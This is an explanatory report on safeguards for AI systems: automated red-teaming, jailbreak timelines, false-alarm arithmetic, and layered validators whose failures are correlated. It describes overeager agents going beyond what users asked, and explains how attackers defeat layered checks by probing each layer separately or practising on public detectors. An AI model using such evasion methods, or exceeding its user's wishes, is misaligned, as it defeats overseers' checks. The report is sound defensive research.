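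Extra samples do not necessarily weaken the defence. He and colleagues' own tool, PIPETTE, collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and its collection gave the best defence in every row. The number of different strategies in a collection seems to be what matters. After finding a strategy that worked, PISmith and RL-Hammer tended to reuse it across tasks in new wording. PIPETTE, by contrast, receives an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy not already covered by its earlier attacks.

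To measure this, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced thousands of these descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. Another model then graded how fully the set explained attacks from an unrelated collection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the collections also differed in size and in how the tools had sampled their attacks.

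This result is compatible with that of Peng and colleagues, whose classifier improved greatly with 1,000 imitations of a single example. They had given the classifier an example of every strategy in the test, and the imitations trained it to recognise those strategies in other forms. More imitations would not have trained it to recognise a seventh strategy. Developers therefore need to generate variants of each known attack and also keep looking for attacks of other kinds.

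He and colleagues retrained an agent to ignore injections, not a validator to detect them, so their numbers do not apply directly to validators. More varied training data probably helps validators too, since it improved Sharma and colleagues' classifiers. Updating a validator also has a clear advantage over retraining the agent, because it leaves the underlying model as capable as before, although the validator can raise false alarms. After reward-based retraining with PISmith's attacks, the Llama agent's completion of ordinary tasks fell from 40% to 26%.

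### Which side does automation help more?

An automated search for jailbreaks works equally well for an attacker and for a developer who wants to find weaknesses before release. The developer can run it without risking a ban, and each fix protects every user at once. But the attacker needs to find only one weakness that the developer's search missed.

The study by He and colleagues includes a test in which both attack and defence were automated. After the full PIPETTE retraining, the researchers attacked three models with programs that rewrote each injection up to about 250 times, learning from the agent's responses. Against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the more effective program succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before retraining and 10% after. Against Qwen3.6-27B, its success rate fell from 70% to 5%. In this test, automation clearly helped the defender more. But small language models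 wrote the attacks without instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

For the safeguards on leading commercial models, the best measure is how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives more detail on the increase from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described. Both tests concerned biological misuse, but the ten-minute success used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak. Some of the fortyfold gain may therefore have come from fixing publicly known weaknesses. AISI attributes the gain partly to developers finding and quickly repairing universal jailbreaks, along with extra monitoring and better safety training.

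AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems. According to the report, updates also cannot help when a developer releases a model's parameters for anyone to download, because users can switch off the validator and the developer cannot fix the downloaded copies.

In 2026, experts were still finding universal jailbreaks within hours. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to the technology news site The Decoder. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and extend its safeguards to cover them. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI still found universal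 jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further work to turn up similar ones. OpenAI's automated search had therefore missed attacks that experts could find, and its fixes apparently did not remove the underlying weakness.

The times of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 do not show that progress stopped, because one test concerned biology and the other cyberattacks. Both times are also for AISI's experts, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI access that an ordinary criminal would not have, including unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some safeguards removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors.

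Tests without that access give a more favourable picture of some models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI had earlier broken GPT-5.6's safeguards, so its better result here could mean that OpenAI's repairs worked, or that AISI's experts were better informed. The differences between companies suggest that how much each developer does with the tools available to everyone matters more than the tools themselves.

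Comparable figures for newer models may be hard to obtain. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that AISI would not get access to test the two companies' new models.

An expert who finds one universal jailbreak per seven-hour working day finds about 20 a month. Even if the developer noticed each one immediately and fixed it within a day, rT in the rate model would be about 0.67, and the system would be free of working jailbreaks only about half the time. To raise that share back to 94%, the developer would have to fix each one in under two and a half hours, at least ten times faster than Cisco's staged release of a new classifier. This assumes that the twentieth jailbreak is as easy to find as the first. The search should get harder if each repair covers a whole strategy, and banning accounts would slow it further. But if repairs cover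 only the exact attacks reported, one persistent expert could outpace the updates.

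## Why not block everything that looks unusual?

Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal activity, so it needs no examples of attacks and could in principle catch a new attack the first time anyone uses it. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the classic version in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which starts from the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally.

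Denning's model keeps a profile of each user's habits. It might record how many files someone reads each day and flag any day when the count is more than d standard deviations from that person's average. The standard deviation measures how much the counts usually vary. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that this rule flags at most 1/d² of normal days, whatever pattern the counts follow. For d = 4 the limit is 6.25%, but if the counts followed a bell curve, the actual rate would be about 1 day in 16,000. Real behaviour rarely follows a bell curve, so the only way to learn the false alarm rate is to measure it.

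### The base-rate problem

Suppose an AI service produces a million outputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its validator flags 90% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless outputs. Each day it therefore flags 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless outputs, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the share of outputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Real alarms then make up pd of all outputs and false alarms make up (1 − p)f, so

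share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When attacks are rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so there are about pd/f real alarms for every false one. Since d cannot exceed 1, f must be no larger than about p for at least half the alarms to be real.

| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Every attack detected | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
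| False alarm rate halved to 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| False alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Ten times as many attacks | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

Halving the false alarm rate nearly doubles the share of alarms that are real, while detecting every attack raises it by less than one percentage point. The last row uses the same validator as the first. A check that is useless when applied to all traffic may therefore work well on traffic where attacks are common, such as that from accounts already under suspicion.

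*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

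Axelsson then looked at published test results. The anomaly detectors' false alarm rates were at least ten times the target, while the best signature-based system in a large US military evaluation came close to it. But Axelsson could find only one suitable study of anomaly detectors. The signature systems also did much worse on attacks that were new to them, which anomaly detection is supposed to catch.

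### Alerts in real networks

Field measurements of Snort, the network monitor that Holm tested, closely resemble the first row of the table. Tjhai and colleagues (2008) found that 96% of Snort's alerts were false when it monitored a university's web server. Sommestad and Franke (2015) put the figure at more than 98% in a cyber security exercise. *Lessons Learned from Experimenting with Machine Learning in Intrusion Analysis* describes a department with a couple of hundred machines where Snort raised hundreds of thousands of alerts a day, most of them false. It attributes this to the effort to avoid missing attacks.

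Snort relies mainly on signatures, so these figures are not evidence against anomaly detection in particular. Any detector with broad enough rules has the same problem when attacks are rare.

The definition of a "false" alert also varies. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed about 115 million alerts from the security team of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were linked to a successful attack. But at least 27% came from real attempts that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched what it was meant to match but there was an innocent explanation. For example, a rule might correctly report an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. An AI validator will have benign triggers too, such as a novelist's scene about a poisoning.

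Even with so many network alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not be detected from them.

Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring a system whose alarms were mostly false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested something close to this on 51 volunteers, many of them students, who sorted simulated login alerts. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alerts took about 40% longer, and typically only a third of the alerts they passed on were real, compared with 80% in the other group. The share of real attacks caught did not differ significantly between the groups. That is mildly reassuring, but the session lasted an hour, and an analyst who has seen mostly false alarms for a year may behave differently. In earlier work on phishing emails cited in the paper,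 people did miss more attacks, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

### Does this apply to language models?

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection was still rare in working networks after so much research. They thought that machine learning was harder to apply to network security than to areas where it had succeeded, such as product recommendations. Most of their reasons also apply to language models, though some apply less than one might expect.

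The difficulty that carries over best to AI systems is that normal activity varies enormously. Sommer and Paxson were writing about network traffic, where even basic measures like the length of connections can change greatly within hours. A general chatbot may write a sonnet, a tax calculation and a database query within the same second, in three languages, so almost any output is unusual compared with most of the others. Normal activity also changes whenever the developer replaces the model or adds a tool.

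Another of their reasons is that unusual behaviour is not necessarily harmful. An assistant writing to a user's new accountant for the first time is unusual but harmless. Harmful behaviour can also look routine, since the hijacked recruitment system approves candidates every day and an unsuitable one may not stand out. Language models may make this problem worse, because a harmful answer can read as smoothly as any other. An attacker can also imitate normal behaviour or, as Axelsson noted, gradually train the detector to treat the attack as normal.

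Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. This matters less for language models, because developers can generate examples of harmful outputs from written rules, as Anthropic did, and train on both kinds. The detector that Zhang and colleagues trained only on harmless prompts shows what happens without such examples. In the service with a million outputs a day, its detection rate of 95% and false alarm rate of 5% would give about 50,000 false alarms for 95 real ones. (A stricter threshold would reduce both numbers.)

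Testing is difficult in both fields because realistic attack data is scarce. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions a detector trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. False alarms are fairly easy to measure, though, because every operator has plenty of harmless traffic. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 prompt injection detectors on two sets of simulated agent tasks. The detectors' ranking by false alarms on one set predicted their ranking on the other well, but their ranking by detection rate did so poorly. A company choosing a detector can therefore learn a lot about false alarms from its own records before it has been attacked.

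Their remaining reason, the high cost of errors, depends on what the system does with an alarm.

### False alerts and false blocks

Reviewers have to spend time on false alerts. A false block inconveniences the user but doesn't need a reviewer, so the share of alarms that are real matters less. In the example above, the validator would wrongly block 11 harmless outputs for each attack it stopped. If each wrong block does $5 of harm to a user and an attack would have done $1,000 of damage, blocking is worthwhile because it does $55 of harm to prevent $1,000 of damage. On a chatbot, the user can usually rephrase the question. For this reason, Anthropic's latest classifiers, which refuse about one ordinary exchange in 2,000, are probably tolerable even if most of those refusals are mistakes.

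False alarms disrupt agents more because agents take many steps. If a check wrongly flags a share f of steps, and any flag ends the task, then a task with n steps avoids a false alarm with probability (1 − f)^n, assuming that the errors are independent. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would stop about 10% of 100-step tasks, and a rate of 1% would stop about 63%.

Liu measured this effect by replaying the correct tool calls for 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. The tasks contained no injections, so every alarm was false. The detectors checked the text each tool returned, before the agent would have read it, but the same arithmetic applies to a validator that checks each action. Liu counted a task as stopped if a detector flagged anything in it, because the application would either drop the text or halt and ask a person.

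| Detector | Harmless tool results flagged | Tasks stopped | Injections caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

These tasks were short, averaging 3.5 tool results each, but two of the detectors still stopped most of them. PIGuard flagged one result, a message confirming that a password had been updated, with the highest possible score. These detectors are trained classifiers, not anomaly detectors in Denning's sense, but they seem to have a similar weakness with unfamiliar text. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails.

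The better detectors show that high false alarm rates are avoidable. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on text in the form that agents receive, which probably helped, although Prompt Guard 2 did nearly as well on false alarms without such training. The zero false alarm rate comes from only 339 tool results, too few to rule out a rate of nearly 1%, and the same detector flagged 0.7% on the second set of tasks. The attacks were also fixed, so the last column is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against an adaptive attacker.

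### Narrower tasks

An agent that does one job has a much smaller range of normal behaviour than a general chatbot. For example, a refund assistant might always look up the order and check the policy before issuing a refund. A refund issued without looking up the order would therefore be suspicious, whatever the customer wrote.

*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that learns such sequences from records of normal tool calls. It flags calls that come in the wrong order and calls that come in the right order but do not make sense together. The review in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* gives its F1 score as above 0.94, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, so the score would fall on a live service where attacks are much rarer than in the test. The detector also needs separate templates for each scenario,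 and the test covered only two.

Older evidence supports this. Two of the systems that came close to Axelsson's target had learned the normal sequences of requests that particular programs make to the operating system, but the study behind them covered only nine programs. Soh and Bonello (2004), in *A New Reduction Method of Intrusion Detection False Alerts Using Snort*, reduced Snort's false alerts to a manageable level on a live network by adding "pass rules", which tell Snort to ignore specified traffic.

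If the normal range is narrow enough, however, a developer can write it as an allowlist and may not need to learn it. Learning is most useful for tasks in between, which have regular patterns that nobody can list completely.

### A second look before blocking

A check that takes little compute can pass doubtful cases to a better one. Anthropic's probes work this way, and so does "auto mode" in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a validator that checks potentially harmful actions before the agent takes them. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first gives a yes-or-no answer. If the filter flags an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

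The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but also let through more of the actions that should have been blocked. The share missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 52 real cases are a small sample, in which 17% is only about nine actions, and they involve overeager agents rather than attackers.

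In the small test, the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the real ones. If a second check did the same for the service with a million outputs, it would leave about 80 real alarms and 47 false ones, so 63% of the alarms would be real instead of 8%. The service would also miss ten more attacks a day.

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 checked actions would still have a 55% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic therefore lets the task continue after a block. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false block usually adds one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks a person. The limit matters because retries also give a hijacked agent more chances to find an action that passes. *TrajAD* (2026) similarly proposes that agents that make mistakes return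 to the faulty step instead of restarting the whole task.

### Review instead of refusal

An alarm can also send an output to a person for review. If each review took 21 seconds, the average for the slower group in the login alert experiment, one person could review the 1,090 daily alarms in the example in six and a half hours. At five minutes each, which seems more realistic for a long conversation, the reviews would take 91 hours, or a full day's work for about 11 people.

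Asking the user is less disruptive than blocking, but people stop paying attention if they are asked too often. Before auto mode, Claude Code's users approved 93% of the actions it asked about. Most of those actions were presumably harmless, so the figure does not show how many harmful ones they approved. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that automatic checks caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests.

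Anomaly detection may be most useful for deciding what a person should review first. Yang and colleagues found that rare patterns of alerts could help separate successful attacks from the rest. A mistake in that ranking blocks nobody, but it can delay the discovery of a real attack. An operator therefore still has to hold a payment or a deletion until someone has checked it, because a review the next day cannot undo either.

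## Do several checks stop what one check misses?

If no single check is good enough, a developer can run several, so that an attack must get past all of them. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one check is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. Only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would then get past all three, a miss rate that nobody knows how to achieve with a single check.

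Using several checks together is called layered defence, or defence in depth among engineers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if the same conditions defeat every measure, all ten fail together 10% of the time, the same rate as a single measure.

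### The arithmetic of common failure

Real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. A common failure is an attack that defeats several checks at once because they share a weakness. Suppose 5% of attacks defeat all three checks in this way, while each check still misses 10% of attacks overall. Each check must then miss about 5.3% of the other attacks, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.1. If those other misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

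0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That joint miss rate is about 5%, fifty times as high as 0.1%. Adding more checks with the same weakness would never bring it below 5%. Even if only one attack in 1,000 defeated all three checks through a shared weakness, the joint miss rate would almost double, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each check misses 10% of attacks in all of these cases. Testers have to run all the checks on the same attacks and count how many attacks get past every check.

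False alarms add up when any one check can block an output. If three checks each independently flag 1% of harmless outputs, together they flag about 3%. If they tend to flag the same outputs, the total is closer to 1%. Similar checks therefore block fewer harmless outputs than varied ones, but they also stop fewer attacks.

A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking an output only when several checks agree. The table uses the same miss rates as before and assumes that false alarms are independent.

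| When the system blocks | Attacks missed if misses are independent | Attacks missed with a 5% common failure | Harmless outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only check flags it | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Any of three checks flags it | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| At least two of three flag it | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.0001% |

If the three checks miss attacks independently, requiring two of them to flag an attack lets through 28 times as many as requiring only one. If they share a weakness, requiring a second flag makes little difference, because most of the attacks that get through would evade all three checks anyway. A developer in that position might as well require two flags and have far fewer false alarms.

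Two-stage filters, such as Anthropic's probe followed by a larger classifier, work like the last row because they block an output only if both stages flag it. An attack therefore needs to evade only one stage, so these filters are not layered defences in the sense used here.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable in a similar way. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method relies on separately written programs failing independently. Engineers were already using it in critical systems. The system that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings, for example, ran two programs and disconnected if they disagreed.

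Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

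Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but not with the limited precision of a computer. Others recognised that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 degrees, but overlooked the case of 180 degrees. The shared mistakes appeared in programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked them up from the same teacher.

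Running several versions still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That is some 36 times as many joint failures as there would be if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also warned that their result might not extend beyond the single application they tested. Their tests were random, whereas an attacker would look for the inputs on which the programs fail together.

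### Why hard cases are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate and have no training in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with a simple model. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on the input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

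E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from one input to another. Under independence there would be only the first term, the average failure rate multiplied by itself. The variance is therefore the excess, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to checks on an AI system. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard and get past any given check 42% of the time, while the rest get past it only 2% of the time. Each check then misses 10% of attacks overall. If the checks fail independently for attacks of the same difficulty, three checks together miss 0.2 × 0.42³ + 0.8 × 0.02³, or about 1.5% of attacks. That is 15 times the 0.1% that the simple calculation gave. The difference arises because some attacks are harder than others, even though none is certain to beat any check.

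This model assumes that the programs, or checks, all come from the same population. If two checks work in different ways, the excess is the covariance of their difficulties, which measures whether attacks that are hard for one are also hard for the other. The covariance can be zero or negative. For example, a paraphrase might get past a list of banned phrases but not past a language model, while a plausible excuse might get a banned phrase past the language model but not past the list. Two checks like these could miss fewer attacks together than two independent checks would.

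### How much did extra antivirus engines help?

Antivirus products offer a larger test with real attacks. The CloudAV study had already found that several products together detect far more than one. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examined combinations more closely. They took 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected over 178 days in 2008 and submitted each one daily, for up to 30 days, to the signature engines of 32 antivirus products. They then excluded the six worst engines, which had each missed more than 10%, to avoid exaggerating the benefit of adding a second engine.

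None of the remaining 26 engines detected everything on its own, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs (about 25%) did, as did 52% of the groups of three and 87% of the groups of five. No program escaped 15 engines on the same day. Vendors also took different amounts of time to write a signature, so a user with two engines was at risk only until the faster vendor finished.

These figures count a program as detected if any engine in the group flagged it. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, a fuller report on the same data, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) measured what happens if engines have to agree. When two engines out of three had to flag a program, only 4.6% of the groups of three detected everything, down from 52% when one was enough. Even so, these groups typically missed about a fifth as much as single engines did, and pairs in which either engine could raise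 the alarm missed about a tenth as much.

A repeat of the study, *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013), found smaller gains. It used 922 programs collected in August 2012 and the best 35 of 42 engines. Fewer than 12% of pairs and fewer than 24% of groups of three detected every program, and some programs escaped as many as 31 engines at once. The limit of 15 engines in the earlier study was therefore specific to that collection.

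The programs in both collections were also much easier for the engines to detect than an adaptive attacker's would be. Decoy computers mostly attract programs that spread indiscriminately, and nobody had written these programs to beat a particular set of engines. The researchers submitted them through VirusTotal, a service that shares every sample with all the vendors, so the tests themselves helped the engines catch up. Each altered copy of a program also counted as a new one, so a few common programs may have supplied much of the data.

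An adaptive attacker can discard every version of their malware that any engine catches and release one that all the engines miss. Protection against that attacker depends on whether such a version exists and how much work it takes to find, and hardly at all on how much ordinary malware gets past all the engines.

Neither study measured false alarms, because all the files were malicious. Fifteen engines together would presumably have raised many more false alarms than a single engine.

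Products from different companies seem to have mostly different flaws. In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Han, Gao and Deng examined more than 6,000 software flaws published in 2007. They found 410 that affected more than one product, but only 29 of these affected products that do the same job. For 20 of the 29, they found attack code for every affected product, and in 14 of those 20 cases the same code worked on all the products.

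### Errors that language models share

Validators that use language models as judges may have more in common than antivirus engines do, because developers train these models in similar ways and on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

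Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In a layered defence, a developer who replaces two weak judges with two strong ones may therefore benefit less from having a second judge.

However, a judge used as a validator outputs only "allow" or "block", so two judges that are wrong about the same attack always give the same wrong answer. The developer mainly needs to know how often both are wrong about the same attack.

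Forecasting gives some indication of whether different models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is inevitable for both models and people, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

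A majority vote does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A validator can use that knowledge by letting any single judge block an output, but users then have to put up with false alarms from every judge.

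### Rules and judges on the same actions

The most direct evidence on validators comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which studies checks on the actions that AI agents propose. Yang compared a layer of 174 fixed text patterns with four language models acting as judges, using 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

| Checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
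|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed the same attacks about as often as independent checks would. The two judges missed the same attacks almost five times as often as independent checks would, so adding the second judge only halved the number of misses.

To compare different combinations, Yang calculated how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

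number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one check)

The two judges were worth ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, layers. All four judges together were worth fewer than two layers, while the rules plus a single judge were worth about two. Judges from different vendors did little better than judges from the same one. For example, a pair from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek was worth about 1.3 layers.

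Yang repeated the test with different versions of the models under slightly different conditions. One judge's miss rate fell from 17% to 4% and its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 20%, but pairs of judges still failed together far more often than a judge and the rules did.

A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the other checks. An extra set of rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, but it caught no attack that any group of three judges had missed. Almost all the attacks it newly recognised were already caught by every judge.

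Two judges may both miss an attack because it is hard to detect, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because they share a more specific weakness. Yang could not tell how much each explanation contributed. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure.

The results for the rules are probably too favourable, because most of the test actions came from the project that wrote the rules, and its developers added rules after seeing some of the misses. On a separate collection about cloud systems, which the standard rules did not cover, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. A layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the judge misses, even if it were fully independent of the judge. On a collection from another team, the rules and judges came only about halfway to independence.

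The test also did not include an adaptive attacker. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and one who controls the text can also aim it at the judges.

### The layers that developers describe

Leading developers have adopted layered defence as a general policy. According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind cites it as a way to prevent misuse in a 2025 paper on its approach to safety, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. OpenAI also combines safety training with separate classifiers. The three layers of Anthropic's first protection against questions about weapons were the model's own training, a classifier for prompts and another for outputs.

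On the sample of red-teamers' prompts, the prompt classifier stopped most of the attacks that the model's training had failed to stop, and the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the rest. In Chang and colleagues' system, the answer check caught only about one in six of the attacks that the prompt check had missed.

Anthropic's two classifiers both learned from examples generated from the same written rules, so a harm that the rules leave out would probably get past both. Yang found only one earlier test of a complete layered defence, which concerned jailbreaks. In that test, every pair of layers that the researchers could measure tended to fail on the same attacks.

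Safety training can have common failures too. Dung and Mai considered seven methods for making models safe and seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the methods that are easiest to add to current models share almost all of these conditions. They are training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned to behave well only during training. Using two of them together may therefore add much less than a full second layer. (This is a reasoned analysis, not an experiment, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.)

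They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances to one that fails less often. Suppose an existing check misses 10% of attacks. Adding a check that misses only 5% would lower the joint miss rate to 5% if the existing check also misses all of those attacks. Adding one that misses 30% would lower it to 3% if its misses are independent of the existing check's.

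A similar problem can affect testing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if the same kind of model writes software, defends it and tests it, some flaws may go unnoticed at all three stages. Likewise, if a developer trains a validator on attacks written by one model and tests it on attacks written by a similar one, the validator may do well only because both models overlooked the same kinds of attack.

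### What an attacker learns from being blocked

Layers also protect less if an attacker can work on them one at a time. Suppose each of three layers independently lets through one try in 100. If the attacker can see which layer blocked each try, getting past the first layer takes about 100 tries. The attacker can then keep what worked and spend about 100 tries on each of the others, for a total of about 300. If the attacker learns only that a try failed, a single try has to get past all three layers at once, which takes about a million tries (100 × 100 × 100).

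An attacker who makes one try every ten seconds needs 50 minutes for 300 tries and almost four months for a million. If the operator bans an account after 100 blocked tries, the attacker also needs about three accounts for 300 tries and 10,000 for a million.

The gap between 300 tries and a million is smaller in practice. A change that gets an attack past one layer may let another layer catch it again, so beating the layers separately can take more than 300 tries. An attacker without feedback can also need far fewer than a million tries if the layers miss the same attacks. If half of the tries that beat one layer beat all three, the attacker needs only about 200.

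An attacker may also be able to get feedback without using the live service. If two of the three layers are products anyone can download, the attacker can practise against them in private and use the live service only for the third, which takes about 100 tries. A developer who builds a defence entirely from public detectors therefore loses much of the benefit of using several.

Scores are especially useful to an attacker because they show whether a failed try came close. Nasr and colleagues had such scores for their search, but they attacked one defence at a time, so their results do not show how many tries it would have taken to beat several defences combined.

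A developer can withhold scores and give the same refusal whichever layer was responsible. But then honest users would not be told what they did wrong, and the system could not explain a block to an agent, as Claude Code does. If answers appear as the model writes them and one stops halfway, the user can also tell that the prompt passed the input check and the output check blocked the answer. To hide this, the system would have to hold back every answer until the output check had finished, so everyone would wait longer.

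### What makes checks fail separately

In Yang's test, the rules and the judges checked essentially the same text, so the difference in method made their failures nearly independent. Adding a judge from another company that used the same method as the existing judges helped much less.

Checks can also differ in the information they receive. In the email assistant example, a judge that reads the stranger's message may be misled by the same hidden instruction as the assistant. Giving the judge only the user's request and the proposed action prevents this, but leaves it with less information. If the user asks the assistant to "pay the invoice that came this morning", the judge needs some reliable way to find out whom the invoice is from. Anthropic's exchange classifier did better because it could read the prompt as well as the answer, which shows that too little information can make a check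 less effective. A developer may therefore want to combine a check that receives all the information with one that receives no text an attacker could have written.

Fixed rules also have the advantage that persuasive text doesn't affect them. They stay the same until somebody edits them, while a judge that runs on a vendor's model may not. In Yang's test, 50 of the 112 batches of actions meant for one judge went to a different version of the model from the one requested, and the change usually appeared only in the log of which model had answered.

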